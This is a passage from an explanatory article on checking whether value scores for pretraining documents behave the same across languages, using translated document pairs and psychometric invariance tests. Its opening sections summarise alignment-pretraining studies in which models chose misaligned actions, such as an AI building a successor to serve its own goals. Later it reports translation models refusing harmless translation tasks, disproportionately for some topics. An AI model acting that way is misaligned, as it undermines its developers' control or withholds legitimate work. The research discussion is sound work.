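# Testing whether a document's value score means the same thing in every language

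## Value scores and what equal meaning across languages requires

A value score is a numerical rating of how far a document expresses or depicts good values, as defined in a written rubric. Developers of large language models can use these scores to choose web pages for pretraining, the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next word across millions of documents. The web is multilingual, and a scorer built and checked in English may give the same content a higher or lower score in Korean or Swahili. A filter that uses those scores would then select text by language as well as by values.

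A value score means the same thing in every language if documents with the same underlying value content get the same expected score whatever their language. Psychologists face the same problem when they translate questionnaires, and they call this property measurement invariance. One can test for it by scoring the same documents in the original and in translation and studying the differences. Nobody appears to have published such a test for value scores on pretraining documents, so the available evidence comes from related work on language models that judge text, reward models (which grade a model's answers during training), classifiers that rate web pages for quality, translated benchmarks, and collections of text with moral labels.

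### Why score documents for values

The case for scoring starts from the claim that a model learns its dispositions, as well as its facts, from pretraining text. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested a narrow version of that claim in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on about 500 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text, then on another 50 billion in a final stage called midtraining, and varied only the text about AI systems.

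The researchers trained one model on the unmodified corpus. For another, they used a keyword blocklist to remove documents that contained a term such as "Skynet" or "large language models", or that combined a word for an intelligent machine with a hostile word such as "manipulates". The blocklist flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data, which they replaced with resampled documents. They trained two more models on the full corpus plus synthetic news articles, research papers, stories and similar documents, which made up about 1% of the total. These documents showed an AI in a high-stakes situation taking the misaligned action in one model's training data and the aligned action in the other's.

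The test consisted of 4,174 short scenarios with two possible actions each. In one scenario, an AI designs its successor and must decide whether the new system will serve the developers' goals or the AI's own. The misalignment rate is the share of misaligned choices, averaged over eight prompt formats.

| Pretraining text | Scenarios with matching synthetic documents | Scenarios without |
|---|---|---|
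| Full corpus | 45% | 40% |
| AI-related documents filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Full corpus plus misaligned-AI documents | 51% | 40% |
| Full corpus plus aligned-AI documents | 9% | 6% |

Adding positive AI discourse did far more than filtering. The right-hand column is the stronger evidence because it is harder to explain by rehearsal of the same scenarios. Once the documents were added, filtering brought only marginal gains. The gap also persisted after post-training, the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. With a prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the full-corpus model still picked the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model with aligned documents.

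The comparison applies only indirectly to value scores, because the blocklist removed documents by topic without grading their values. It excluded thoughtful essays on AI ethics along with material about killer robots. Still, the result suggests that a value score may be more useful for finding good documents to repeat than for finding bad ones to discard.

Tice and colleagues describe their models as "trained in English". The only multilingual data came from the Aya collection, which supplied about 100,000 of the 2.15 million fine-tuning conversations and about 6,500 of the 260,000 preference pairs used in post-training. They do not break down their main results by language, so the study leaves open whether good documents in Hindi would have the same effect on a model as good documents in English did.

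How far the effect generalizes is also disputed. In OpenAI's March 2026 report *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, researchers midtrained a model about the size of o4-mini on 340 million tokens of the same synthetic documents. Answers to the multiple-choice scenarios moved in the expected direction, but in more realistic chat and agent tests it made little consistent difference whether the documents had shown aligned or misaligned AIs. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 190 million tokens about a fictional charter for dispatching ships. The model followed the charter in 90% of cases where charter and profit conflicted, but in 13% once 2% of the later fine-tuning examples favoured profit. However, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results in *Model Spec Midtraining*, where documents about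 a model's intended principles can change which values it adopts from identical later training.

In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) provide the closest example of a value score in use. They scored all of the roughly 500 million documents in a 500-billion-token corpus for harm from 0 to 5. They counted documents scoring 3 or higher as harmful, and these contained 5.5% of the tokens. In one run they kept the model from learning from those documents. In others they left them in and inserted short first-person reflections that commented on the content in light of a written constitution, and they added reflections to an equal amount of harmless text. Models trained with the reflections from the start of pretraining followed the constitution better than the filtered model and chose more safely in unfamiliar moral dilemmas. The score determined which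 documents to remove and which harmful documents to comment on, so an error in it would have affected both choices.

Ordinary practice is still narrower. The pretraining filters in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) cover adult content and personal data, and leave detection of individual harms to future training. Some proposals go much further. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) proposes keeping candidate documents that lie close to a target in the space of basic human values mapped by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. *Positive Alignment* (2026) proposes favouring prosocial text and giving extra weight to ethical frameworks from many cultures, so that no single group's outlook dominates. A scorer that marked down documents in some of those cultures' languages would work against that aim.

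### From a rubric to a score for every page

The usual scoring method comes from work on educational quality rather than values. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes how the developers of FineWeb-Edu, an English corpus, used Llama-3-70B-Instruct to score 460,000 web pages. They gave the model each page with a rubric of additive points and asked for a total from 0 to 5. The developers found that this worked better than a single overall rating, because the model could build the score one criterion at a time.

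Scoring everything with the large model would cost too much. *LittleLearner* (2026) estimates that labelling all of FineWeb-Edu with a commercial language model would cost about 46 million dollars. The FineWeb developers therefore trained a small model to predict the large model's scores. An embedding model turns each page into a list of numbers that summarises its content, and a linear regression predicts the score from those numbers. They fitted the regression on 410,000 of the scored pages, held back the other 50,000 to test it, and kept pages whose predicted score rounded to at least 3. On the held-back pages, the small model reached an F1 score of 82% (a measure that combines the share of its picks that are right with the share of the right pages that it picks), taking the large model's labels as the truth. Running the small model over 15 trillion tokens took 6,000 hours of GPU time.

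Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, followed the same plan to build the harm classifier that Minder and colleagues used. A language model graded web pages for harm from 0 to 5 and gave a short reason for each grade, and a classifier on top of an English embedding model learned to reproduce the grades. The paper attributes the training labels to GPT-4, GPT-4o-mini and experts in different places. This inconsistency matters because whoever assigned the labels determined what a score of 3 means.

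A made-up rubric can illustrate value scores. It has five yes/no criteria, worth one point each, so the total runs from 0 to 5.

| Criterion | Question to the scorer |
|---|---|
| Care for others | Does the document present helping or protecting others as good? |
| Honesty | Does it present truthfulness as good, or deceit as wrong? |
| Fairness | Does it favour judging people by the same standards? |
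| Respect for legitimate authority | Does it treat rightful authority as deserving respect? |
| Restraint in using power | Does it favour holding back power that someone could abuse? |

A folk tale about a judge who returns a bribe and hears a poor widow's case like any other would earn a point each for honesty and fairness, and perhaps one for restraint, for a total of 2 or 3. Changing the language can affect whether the tale gets the point for restraint.

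The total is a special case of the formula that *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (2026) uses to grade model answers. The formula adds up the weights of the criteria that a text meets and divides by the sum of all weights. With five equal weights, multiplying the result by five gives the score above. The scorer can judge each criterion in a separate call or all five in one, which takes less compute but may let one answer influence the next. A small classifier can also score the criteria separately. The one in *Edu-QuRating* (2026) returns six criterion scores for each text, whereas the FineWeb-Edu classifier returns a single number, which doesn't show which criterion changed.

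A classifier trained to imitate a rater's scores adds weaknesses of its own. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) found that rewriting pages in the style of Wikipedia raised the FineWeb-Edu classifier's scores in all 26 subject areas. Translation also changes style, so a value classifier with a similar weakness could score a translation differently even if it expresses the same values. Length also matters because the FineWeb-Edu classifier accepts at most 512 tokens. *Effective Synthetic Data Curation Requires Group-Level Signals* (2026) scored longer texts in chunks and averaged the results, but a translation often takes more tokens than its original, so the two versions may be split in different places.

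### Measurement invariance and its three levels

Psychometricians, who study psychological measurement, describe each criterion in each language with a small equation:

x = intercept + loading × value content + error

Here x is the scorer's answer, 1 for yes and 0 for no. Value content is what the rubric is meant to measure, and it can't be observed directly. The intercept is the expected answer for a document with no value content, and the loading is how steeply the expected answer rises as value content grows. Error covers everything else that affects the answer, such as ambiguous passages, the wording of the prompt and chance, and it averages to zero. Since x can only be 0 or 1, its expected value is the probability of a yes. A straight line is therefore an approximation, tolerable in the middle of the range but poor near the ends, where an S-shaped curve fits better.

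The strict definition of invariance is F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y). William Meredith gave it in 1993, and *Position* (2025) restates it in a critique of human tests for AI. It means that documents with the same level y of value content ξ have the same whole distribution of scores X, whatever their group g, which here is the language. Equal expected scores are a weaker requirement because they allow the scorer to be noisier in one language. That noise matters to a filter because it moves more documents across the cut-off by chance.

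Researchers usually test invariance in three steps, each adding a constraint to the one before.

**Configural invariance** requires the five criteria to reflect the same underlying quantity in both languages, though intercepts and loadings may differ. If the scorer mistook polite forms of address in Korean text for respect for authority, its answers on that criterion would track formality and no longer correlate with the other four. The total would then combine different things in the two languages. Where configural invariance holds, one can compare which criteria go together in each language.

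**Metric invariance** requires the loadings to be the same in every language. Suppose value content runs from 0 to 1, and the honesty criterion has an intercept of 0.1 in both languages but a loading of 0.8 in English and 0.4 in Korean. Two documents with value contents of 0.25 and 0.75 then have expected answers of 0.3 and 0.7 in English, but 0.2 and 0.4 in Korean, so the same difference in value content produces half as large a difference in Korean. With equal loadings, it would produce the same difference in both languages, and differences between documents could be compared across languages. Levels still couldn't be, because the intercepts might differ, just as two thermometers with equal degrees can have different zero points.

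**Scalar invariance** also requires equal intercepts, and a single cut-off for all languages depends on it. If all five criteria have a loading of 0.8 in both languages, with an intercept of 0.1 in English and 0 in Korean, a document with a value content of 0.7 has an expected total of 3.3 in English and 2.8 in Korean. A filter that keeps totals of 3 or more would tend to keep the English version and drop the Korean one, even though the ranking within each language is the same. Intercepts can also shift in opposite directions on two criteria and leave the total unchanged. This is one reason to look for differential item functioning, which is a difference between languages in how a single criterion behaves for documents of equal value content.

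In questionnaire research, the test compares how well three models fit the data, one for each level. *Building Resilience to Misinformation* (2026) applies it to a media-literacy questionnaire used in the United States and Singapore. Forcing the loadings to be equal changed the comparative fit index, a measure of fit on which 1 is perfect, by 0.0032, and forcing the intercepts to be equal changed it by a further 0.0079. Both changes are under the limit of 0.01 that *Potential of large language model-powered nudges* (2025) applies to the same index, so the scale passes by that standard. A developer of a corpus filter would learn little from such a pass, because fit indices are not in score points and do not show how many documents a remaining shift would push across the cut-off.

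### Why the test needs document pairs

Comparing the average scores of ordinary web pages in each language cannot show whether the scorer behaves the same way across languages. Adding up the five equations of the last example gives an expected total of 0.5 + 4 × value content in English. Suppose English pages average 2.1 and Korean pages 1.6. The scorer's intercepts may be 0.1 lower in Korean on each criterion, while the pages have the same average value content. Or the scorer may behave identically, and the Korean sample may have an average value content of 0.275 where the English sample has 0.4, perhaps because it holds more product listings and fewer advice columns. Both explanations predict the same two averages, so adding more pages would make the averages more precise without showing which explanation is correct.

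Comparisons of language-model judges have the same problem. In *Cross-Lingual Stability of LLM Judges Under Controlled Generation* (2026), a judge graded 100 generated conversations per model in each of several languages. The researchers held the generation procedure constant, but they acknowledge that their results also reflect differences in how well the generators write each language.

The questionnaire method can't fully separate a real difference between groups from a difference in how the scale works either. Researchers can still test a scale on groups as different as Americans and Singaporeans because the relations among several items carry information that an average lacks. These relations can show that one criterion is out of line with the rest, but not that all criteria have shifted together in proportion to their loadings. That kind of shift does the most harm to a multilingual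 filter. In the example, a drop of 0.1 in every intercept looks exactly like 0.125 less value content in every document, and the model fits equally well either way.

A document pair, one document in two languages, breaks the tie. Write the equation for each version and subtract:

difference in x = difference in intercepts + (difference in loadings × value content) + difference in errors

Both documents in a pair have the same value content, so differences in content can't explain differences in their scores. If the loadings are equal, the average score difference over many pairs estimates the gap between the intercepts. Unequal loadings make the score difference widen or narrow as value content rises, and this will be visible in pairs that span the whole range.

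Existing work on quality classifiers also uses translation, but it mostly assumes what such a test would check. *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025) translated 50 English pages into Romanian and kept their English scores to align the two scales. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (Sabolčec, Messmer and colleagues, 2026) translated about 5 million pages from 100 languages into English, scored the translations with English classifiers, and trained a multilingual classifier to predict those scores from the original text. For languages outside the training set, the paper checked the classifier by correlating its scores with scores given by language models. A correlation does not change when every score in a language drops by half a point, so this check can confirm the ranking but miss a failure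 of scalar invariance. The ranking is enough for the paper's filter, which keeps the top 10% of pages in each language.

Subtracting the score of a text from the score of its translation works only if the translator has kept the value content intact. A text may also score differently merely because it is a translation, whatever language it is in.

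## Building and checking the document pairs

A tester can collect documents that people have already translated, or create new pairs with machine translation. Human translations are usually more accurate, but they come from a narrow range of writing. Machine translation can cover any page that a pretraining filter might process, but the tester has to check for more errors.

### Where the texts come from

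Most publicly available human translation comes from institutions. *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026) lists European Parliament proceedings, EU law, UN documents and news commentary as typical high-quality sources, and notes that professional translation is slow and expensive. In *UPRPRC*, Lu, Tang and colleagues (2025) assembled 162,336 UN documents from 2000 to 2023 in the UN's six official languages. They matched paragraphs across languages and used three language models to check whether samples of the matched paragraphs belonged together. Depending on the model, between 94% and 99% of documents passed a strict test in which one mismatch failed the whole document. This shows that the right paragraphs were matched, but not that the translators kept the force of every phrase. The matching method discards paragraphs that share too few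 words with their counterparts, so a tester who needs complete documents should start from the unmatched files, which the researchers also publish.

The larger weakness of these documents is their narrow range of content. UN reports seldom contain insults, jokes or advice to deceive, so a scorer would probably give most of them similar scores on criteria such as honesty. News adds crime and conflict, and TED talk subtitles, which volunteers translate, add personal stories and persuasion, but editors prepare both for a general audience. The choice is narrower for languages with few resources. *OpenWHO* (2025) offers 2,978 parallel documents, all about health, with more than 50 each in languages such as Tetun, Kazakh and Georgian.

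Parallel pages already on the web provide more documents and language pairs. *HPLT 3.0* (2025) matched about 230 million documents across 406 language pairs. However, these pages rarely come with a record of who or what translated them, or of which version came first.

Several groups have machine-translated web pages on a similar scale. In *MultiSynt/MT*, Idahl, Tiedemann and colleagues (2026) translated about 155 million English pages into 36 languages. They used more than one system for some languages, so a tester can compare translations of the same page. *Multilingual Language Model Pretraining using Machine-translated Data* describes a translation of FineWeb-Edu into nine languages. FineTranslations contains pages in more than 500 languages that its developers translated into English with the model Gemma3 27B, according to InfoQ's *Hugging Face Releases FineTranslations, a Trillion-Token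 Multilingual Parallel Text Dataset* (2026).

The two corpora translated from English contain only text that passed the filters used to select their sources. Idahl and colleagues used only the pages that a quality classifier scored highest, and they warn that this pool favours factual, formal prose over oral, vernacular and culturally local text. It will contain few rants, sermons and confessional forum posts, which are the texts where a value score matters most. A tester who wants those has to sample an unfiltered crawl and translate the pages.

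Fresh pages also reduce the risk of contamination, where the scorer has already been trained on the test documents. Lu and colleagues publish their corpus for training language models, and a scorer trained on both the English and Arabic versions of a UN resolution may score the Arabic version more consistently than it would an unfamiliar page. *How to Use Parallel Data for Multilingual Pretraining* (2026) reports earlier findings that parallel text does affect models, which translate less well when developers remove naturally occurring bilingual documents from the training data. If familiarity makes scores more consistent, testing on a well-known corpus will make drift look smaller than it is on the open web.

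| Source of pairs | Accuracy | Range of subject and register | Chance that the scorer saw the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parliament, UN and legal texts | High | Narrow and formal | High, often in both languages |
| News and talks | Usually high | Wider, but edited for the public | High |
| Parallel pages found on the web | Uneven, translator often unknown | Wide | High |
| Published machine translations | Varies with the system and language | Depends on the source corpus, often formal | High for the original, rising for the translation |
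| New machine translations of recent pages | Varies, so the tester must check it | As wide as the sample | Low if the page is newer than the scorer's training data |

The last row suits the main test best because it resembles what the filter will process. A smaller set of human translations is still worth scoring as well, because drift that appears only in the machine-translated set is more likely to come from the translator or the kind of text than from the scorer.

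### Sampling across the score range

A random sample of web pages would waste most of the translation budget on documents far from the cut-off. Documents above it can be rare, as they were in the corpus that Minder and colleagues scored for harm. A tester should instead draw a set number of documents from each score band, enough to show whether drift grows with value content. The sample should also include extra documents on both sides of the cut-off, where a small drift can change the filter's decision.

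For a filter that keeps totals of 3 or more, 1,000 pairs might divide as follows.

| Score of the original | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the corpus (invented) | 40% | 30% | 18% | 8% | 3% | 1% |
| Pairs in the sample | 100 | 150 | 300 | 300 | 100 | 50 |

To describe the whole corpus, the averages then need to be weighted by each band's share of the corpus. Suppose translation leaves scores unchanged for documents in the two lowest bands and lowers all other scores by 0.5. The unweighted average drop in the sample is 0.375, because 750 of the 1,000 pairs come from the affected bands. Those bands hold only 30% of the documents in the corpus, so the weighted average drop is 0.15.

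Choosing documents by their scores also biases the comparison between languages. A page lands in a high band partly because of its values and partly because the scorer overrated it, and that error will not fully repeat in the translation. Suppose the English and Korean scores of the same documents correlate at 0.8 and have the same average and spread, so there is no offset. English pages chosen for scoring 2 points above the average will score about 1.6 points above it in Korean. This drop of 0.4 at the top, and the matching rise at the bottom, look just like a smaller loading in Korean.

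Sorting documents into bands with a different scorer reduces this problem, as long as the two scorers make different mistakes. The tester can also draw half the pairs from English originals, banded by their English scores, and half from Korean originals, banded by their Korean scores. The false drop then appears on the Korean side in one half and on the English side in the other, so it largely cancels when the tester averages the two halves.

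Each band should also mix genres. If every high-scoring document is a charity appeal and every low-scoring one is a crime report, a difference in how the scorer scores Korean crime reports will look like a difference in how it scores all Korean documents with little value content.

### Which way to translate

Translating out of English is convenient because English has the most text and the best-tested scorers. But the resulting Korean documents discuss American schools, British elections and English proverbs. To measure what such text lacks, Idahl and colleagues trained models on either native Norwegian text or translations from English. Throughout training, the models trained on native text were better at completing Norwegian idioms and answering quiz questions from the national broadcaster. The experiment did not involve a scorer, but it shows that fluent translations can leave out local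 ways of speaking. A scorer could therefore treat translated English pages consistently and still misjudge an essay written in Korean about duty to one's parents.

Translating into English starts from native documents, which are what the filter will score. Any translation errors are then in the English version, and they are likely to be worst for the languages that most need testing. *Translate, then Detect* (2025) found that translating posts into English before classifying them for toxicity helped more in languages with more web text and better machine translation. When testing value scores in a language with weak machine translation, it would be hard to tell a bad translation from a bad score.

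The better design translates documents in both directions, with the originals from each language matched for genre and score band. This covers local as well as imported content. A tester also needs both directions to separate the effect of the language from the effect of translation.

### Prompting the translator

Translators working for publishers routinely improve a text, but translations for document pairs should not do this, because a politer or better-argued version may deserve a different score. *When the Gold Standard isn't Necessarily Standard* (Nishimwe, Sagot and Bawden, 2025) compares the translation instructions for four collections of social media posts. All four had translators correct grammar and spelling and keep open profanity, but they differed on stretched words, capitals and slang. One standardised almost all informal writing, while another kept most of it.

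Language models tend to correct text when the prompt doesn't tell them whether to. Nishimwe and colleagues also describe a kind of censorship that users can expect from machine output, such as changing "fucked up" to "made a mistake", or a figurative remark about killing oneself to one about harming oneself. Both changes make the speaker sound more restrained. A scorer could then answer a criterion differently, and a tester would wrongly attribute the difference to the language.

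Existing prompts deal with parts of this. Skórski (2026), in *Moral Semantics Survive Machine Translation*, told the model to preserve slang, vulgarity, sarcasm, humour and aggression, and gave it one worked example for each platform. The examples need as much care as the rules. The Twitter example turns "smh" ("shaking my head", a mild sign of dismay) into a Polish swear word, even though the rules in the same prompt list "smh" as an abbreviation to leave unchanged. Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, translated whole English web documents into Spanish for a study of benchmarks. They told the model to translate everything whatever the topic, add no comments and never refuse, but they also asked for "natural, fluent Spanish", which could lead the model to tidy up clumsy writing.

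A prompt for value-score pairs could combine the two approaches:

> Translate the whole document from English into Korean. Keep every claim, joke, insult and moral judgement, at the same strength as in the original. Do not explain irony. Where the writing is crude, clumsy or full of mistakes, make the Korean equally so. Keep it clear whether the author or someone the author quotes holds each opinion. Do not soften, correct, summarise or comment. Return only the translation.

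The translation prompt leaves out the rubric because a translator that knows the criteria may emphasize the passages relevant to them. Even without the rubric, a translator working from English into Korean has to add information, because Korean verb endings mark how much respect the speaker shows the listener and English has no equivalent. That information bears directly on a criterion such as respect for legitimate authority. The most neutral instruction is to use the verb endings that a Korean writer would choose in that kind of text.

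#### Long documents

Older translation systems work one sentence at a time. For their largest set of translations, Idahl and colleagues split each page into sentences, translated them separately and put the page back together. A sentence such as "What a fine example he set" may be praise or mockery depending on the paragraph before it, but a sentence-level system translates it without that paragraph. Large language models can translate a whole page at once, but they sometimes stop early or repeat text.

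Janeiro and colleagues removed Spanish translations that were nearly empty, over ten times the original's length, or under 20% of its length when the original exceeded 200 characters. They also removed documents whose first 500 characters were in the wrong language. These limits suit a training corpus of 120 billion tokens, where a few bad pages do little harm, but they are too loose for document pairs. A translation that stops halfway passes all of them, yet it can omit the moral of a folk tale or an advice column, which often comes in the last paragraph. A tester can set a narrow range of length ratios for each language, compare the number of paragraphs, and check that the last paragraph of the original has a counterpart. Pages too long for one call can be translated in sections, with the previous section and its translation supplied as context.

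#### Refusals

Some models decline to translate hateful, violent or sexual text. The rates can be low on ordinary material. *MultiSlav* (2025) counted 109 empty responses from GPT-3.5 (0.55%) and 23 from PaLM-2 (0.12%) on a standard set of test sentences. The target language also mattered. A model translated an English sentence about an exploding apartment into Polish, but the same sentence triggered the content filter when the target was Czech. A sample for value scoring contains far more hateful, violent or sexual text than a standard test set, especially in its low bands.

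Dropping the documents that a model refuses to translate would bias the sample. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine models on rewriting hate speech in harmless terms and found that they refused disproportionately often when the content targeted nationality, religion or political ideology. Translation is a different task, but a similar pattern would remove many of the documents whose scores are most likely to differ between languages.

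The tester therefore has to detect refusals first. When a document should be in Spanish, a language filter catches a refusal in English but misses one in Spanish. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026), which had models edit offensive posts, found that a language model judge recognised refusals better than keyword matching did. The study asked the judge twice and counted a refusal if either answer was yes. *Translate, then Detect* used its own detector, which worked well for German and Thai but raised false alarms in Malayalam and Levantine Arabic, so someone should read a sample of flagged texts in each language.

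When a model refused to translate a document, Janeiro and colleagues retried with more randomness in the output. Switching to a model trained for translation may work better, since *Translate, then Detect* found that this training lowered refusal rates. If some documents still fail, a human translator can translate a sample of them, and the tester can report how many documents are still missing in each language and score band.

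### Checking that the values survived

Suppose a long page of workplace advice contains the sentence "Never cover for a colleague who lies to a customer", and the translation drops the "never". The translated page now recommends deceit in one place, which may change its honesty score. The three common checks are not equally likely to catch this error.

**Embedding similarity** is the check that requires the fewest resources. It is the cosine of the angle between the two texts' embeddings from a multilingual model such as LaBSE, and it equals 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction. It detects translations of the wrong page, untranslated passages and gross omissions. It is poor at detecting a sentence whose meaning has been reversed, because the sentence still has the same topic and nearly the same words. These reversals are even harder to detect in longer pages. If a page has 50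 sentences with an average similarity of 0.90, and reversing one sentence lowers its similarity from 0.90 to 0.70, the page's average drops by only 0.004.

Similarity scores also predict classifier behaviour less well than their users hope. In *Large Language Models for Mental Health*, Raihan, Puspo and colleagues (2026) translated eight sets of posts about depression and suicide into English and back, then had models classify them. They report a link between translation quality and classification accuracy. Yet with step-by-step prompting, GPT-4o's F1 score fell by exactly 0.07 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's by 0.06 on all eight sets, although LaBSE similarity ranged from 0.86 in Portuguese to 0.36 in Spanish. Such uniform drops are odd across six languages, and they give no sign that similarity predicts how far a classifier's score will fall. The researchers also caution that automatic measures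 may miss subtle distortions.

In a **language-model audit**, a model directly checks whether a translation preserves meaning. Janeiro and colleagues had three models rate 500 of their Spanish documents from 1 to 5 for meaning, fluency and completeness. Claude and Gemini gave average meaning scores of 4.65 and 4.69, but GPT's average was 4.18, so a rating is hard to interpret without knowing which model gave it. An average also hides rare failures, since a page with one reversed sentence may still deserve a 4 for meaning overall. It works better to have the model go through the page sentence by sentence and list every place where the translation changes who approves of what, or how strongly. The auditor should be a different model from the translator and the scorer, because a model that misread a sarcastic sentence when translating it may misread it again when checking.

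The tester can estimate what share of errors the auditor misses by planting some. If the tester reverses the meaning of one sentence in each of 50 good translations and the auditor finds 30 of them, the auditor misses about 40% of such reversals, and its count for the remaining pages is too low by a similar proportion.

**Bilingual human reading** is still the standard for checking irony, tone and implied approval, but people can't read many pages. Idahl and colleagues chose their translation systems with one native speaker per language, who read 10 documents from each system and rated mainly fluency. They present this as a way to rank systems, not as proof of quality. Ten documents would be far too few for checking value scores. If one translation in ten changes a moral stance, a reader of 10 documents has a 35% chance of seeing no such changes. If a careful reader finds none in 100, the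 true rate is probably below 3%.

Tired readers can miss a dropped "never" when the translation reads smoothly. Two people should independently read each page with the original and translation side by side, and apply the rubric's criteria to both without seeing the scorer's answers. Their disagreements show how much the "same value content" depends on interpretation. The tester should also set the rules for discarding a pair before looking at its scores, because removing pairs for having different scores would hide the drift that the test is meant to find.

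### What the English–Polish study found

Skórski's study comes closest to a full trial of these methods on moral text. It uses 51,744 English posts, 17,886 from Reddit and 33,858 from Twitter, that trained annotators had labelled for the five moral foundations of a theory in moral psychology: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Claude Sonnet 4.6 translated the posts into Polish for about $200. Skórski refined the prompts on samples of about 200 posts from each of ten sub-collections, on subjects such as everyday moral dilemmas, US politics, the MeToo movement and Hurricane Sandy.

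The mean LaBSE similarity between original and translation was 0.889, compared with about 0.30 for unrelated texts. Skórski treats 0.80 as the threshold for strong equivalence, and slightly more than 5% of posts fell below it. Centred kernel alignment, which compares the pattern of similarities among all the originals with the pattern among all the translations, was 0.860, where 1 means the patterns are identical.

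Claude Sonnet then audited about 200 posts per sub-collection for tone, slang, formatting and names, and gave an average score of 8.9 out of 10. It found no fault in 94.6% of posts, minor faults in 3.9%, and errors such as bad grammar, reversed meaning or refusals in 1.5%. The paper describes the scores as human-validated, but Claude Sonnet had also translated the posts. The similarity and audit results also conflict for the Hurricane Sandy posts, which had the lowest average similarity of the ten groups, 0.843, but tied for the highest audit score, 9.5.

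Skórski found one kind of error by hand that he calls register escalation. In one post, a Reddit user asks whether he was in the wrong for sleeping with a woman to break up a couple. The Polish translation is grammatical and describes the same act, but it translates the neutral "sleeping with" as a coarse verb. This would barely change a similarity score, but it might lower the post's value score by making the author seem more contemptuous of the woman.

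The final check trained classifiers to recognise each foundation and compared their AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. This curve plots the share of labelled posts that a classifier catches against the share of unlabelled posts that it flags by mistake, as the cut-off moves from strict to lenient. The area under it has a simple meaning:

AUC = P(labelled post scores higher) + ½ × P(the two tie)

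Here one picks a post with the label and a post without it at random. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1.

| Foundation | Reddit, English | Reddit, Polish | Twitter, English | Twitter, Polish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | 0.801 | 0.785 | 0.837 | 0.818 |
| Care | 0.850 | 0.843 | 0.845 | 0.835 |
| Fairness | 0.776 | 0.771 | 0.843 | 0.830 |
| Loyalty | 0.785 | 0.775 | 0.806 | 0.792 |
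| Sanctity | 0.766 | 0.765 | 0.813 | 0.802 |

Most gaps are 0.02 or smaller, and authority has the largest in both collections. The gaps vary more within the sub-collections, with a median of 0.018 and a maximum of 0.047, for authority in posts about the All Lives Matter slogan. A small gap can also be uninformative. On a set of hate-speech tweets, where vulgarity and dialect make translation hardest, English and Polish results hardly differed, but the English classifier scored only 0.51 to 0.60, which left little room for translation to lower its score.

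#### Why near-equal AUC does not mean equal scores

AUC depends only on rank order. Suppose two labelled posts score 4 and 3 in English and two unlabelled posts score 2 and 1, so the AUC is 1. If every Polish version scores a point lower, the labelled posts score 3 and 2, the unlabelled ones score 1 and 0, and the AUC is still 1. But a filter that keeps scores of 3 or more accepts two of the posts in English and only one in Polish. *Translate, then Detect* uses AUC because it avoids choosing a threshold. That makes AUC reasonable for comparing classifiers but poor for checking a filter with a fixed cut-off.

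Skórski also trained a separate classifier for each language. If translation had weakened expressions of care by the same amount in every post, the Polish classifier would have learned from its training labels to recognise the weaker form. A value scorer that applies one rubric and one scale to every language cannot adjust in this way.

Those labels came from the English posts. Nobody asked Polish readers whether the translated posts still expressed care or respect for authority. If a translation lost a post's moral point, the post kept its label, and a classifier could still predict that label from the topic. According to the study, this limitation rules out measuring any shift in the labels between cultures.

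The four checks are also less independent than the study suggests. The similarity score, the kernel alignment and the main classifiers all use LaBSE embeddings, so none of them can detect a nuance that LaBSE doesn't capture. However, Skórski fully trained a different model, mDeBERTa, on the posts in each language and again reports gaps below 0.02, which makes it less likely that the near-parity results only from using LaBSE.

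Skórski attributes the authority gap to a real cultural difference in how Polish discourse expresses authority, not to translation error. He did not test this, but suggests that native speakers could label a Polish sample to check. One problem with his explanation is that the Polish texts are translations of English posts, not original Polish writing. The data would also fit if the translator changed the wording of commands and deference, or if LaBSE represents that wording less well in Polish.

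The study provides good evidence that careful machine translation of short posts keeps enough moral content to sort them within one language. It doesn't show whether a single scorer would give both versions the same score. Skórski offers the translated posts to academic researchers on request, so someone could now score each post in both languages with one rubric and calculate the difference.

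## Scoring the pairs and measuring drift in the total score

Once the document pairs pass the checks, the tester scores both versions of each document and studies the differences. Only the document's language can change between the two scorings. If the scorer is a prompted language model, the tester has to keep the rubric in one language and also fix the language in which the model writes its reasons, which is easy to overlook.

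### The language of the rubric

A language model can score a Korean document with a rubric in English or Korean. Most developers keep the rubric in English. *Evaluating the Limits of Large Language Models in Multilingual Legal Reasoning* (2025) gives the usual reason, that the quality of the prompt's translation then can't affect the scores. For instance, a Korean rubric might translate "legitimate authority" with a word that suggests only the state, and the scorer might stop giving the point for respect towards grandparents. But it may be easier for a model to compare a Korean text with a criterion in Korean.

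Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026), in *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, measured how the prompt's language affects language-model judges on ordinary tasks, not on value scoring. Four models rated translations, summaries, answers to questions and solutions to maths problems from 1 to 5. Most of these texts were reference answers written by people. The researchers compared ratings given under an English prompt with ratings of the same texts when the instructions and rubric were in the text's own language.

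| Language of the text | Aya Expanse 32B | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen2.5 32B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | +0.22 | +1.84 | −0.91 | −0.58 |
| Persian | −1.19 | +1.25 | −0.37 | −0.78 |
| Swahili | −1.20 | +1.33 | −0.49 | −0.06 |
| Yoruba | −2.16 | +0.76 | +0.03 | −0.02 |
| Kinyarwanda | +0.02 | +0.38 | −0.05 | +0.05 |
| Average of 19 languages | −0.32 | +0.83 | −0.20 | −0.10 |

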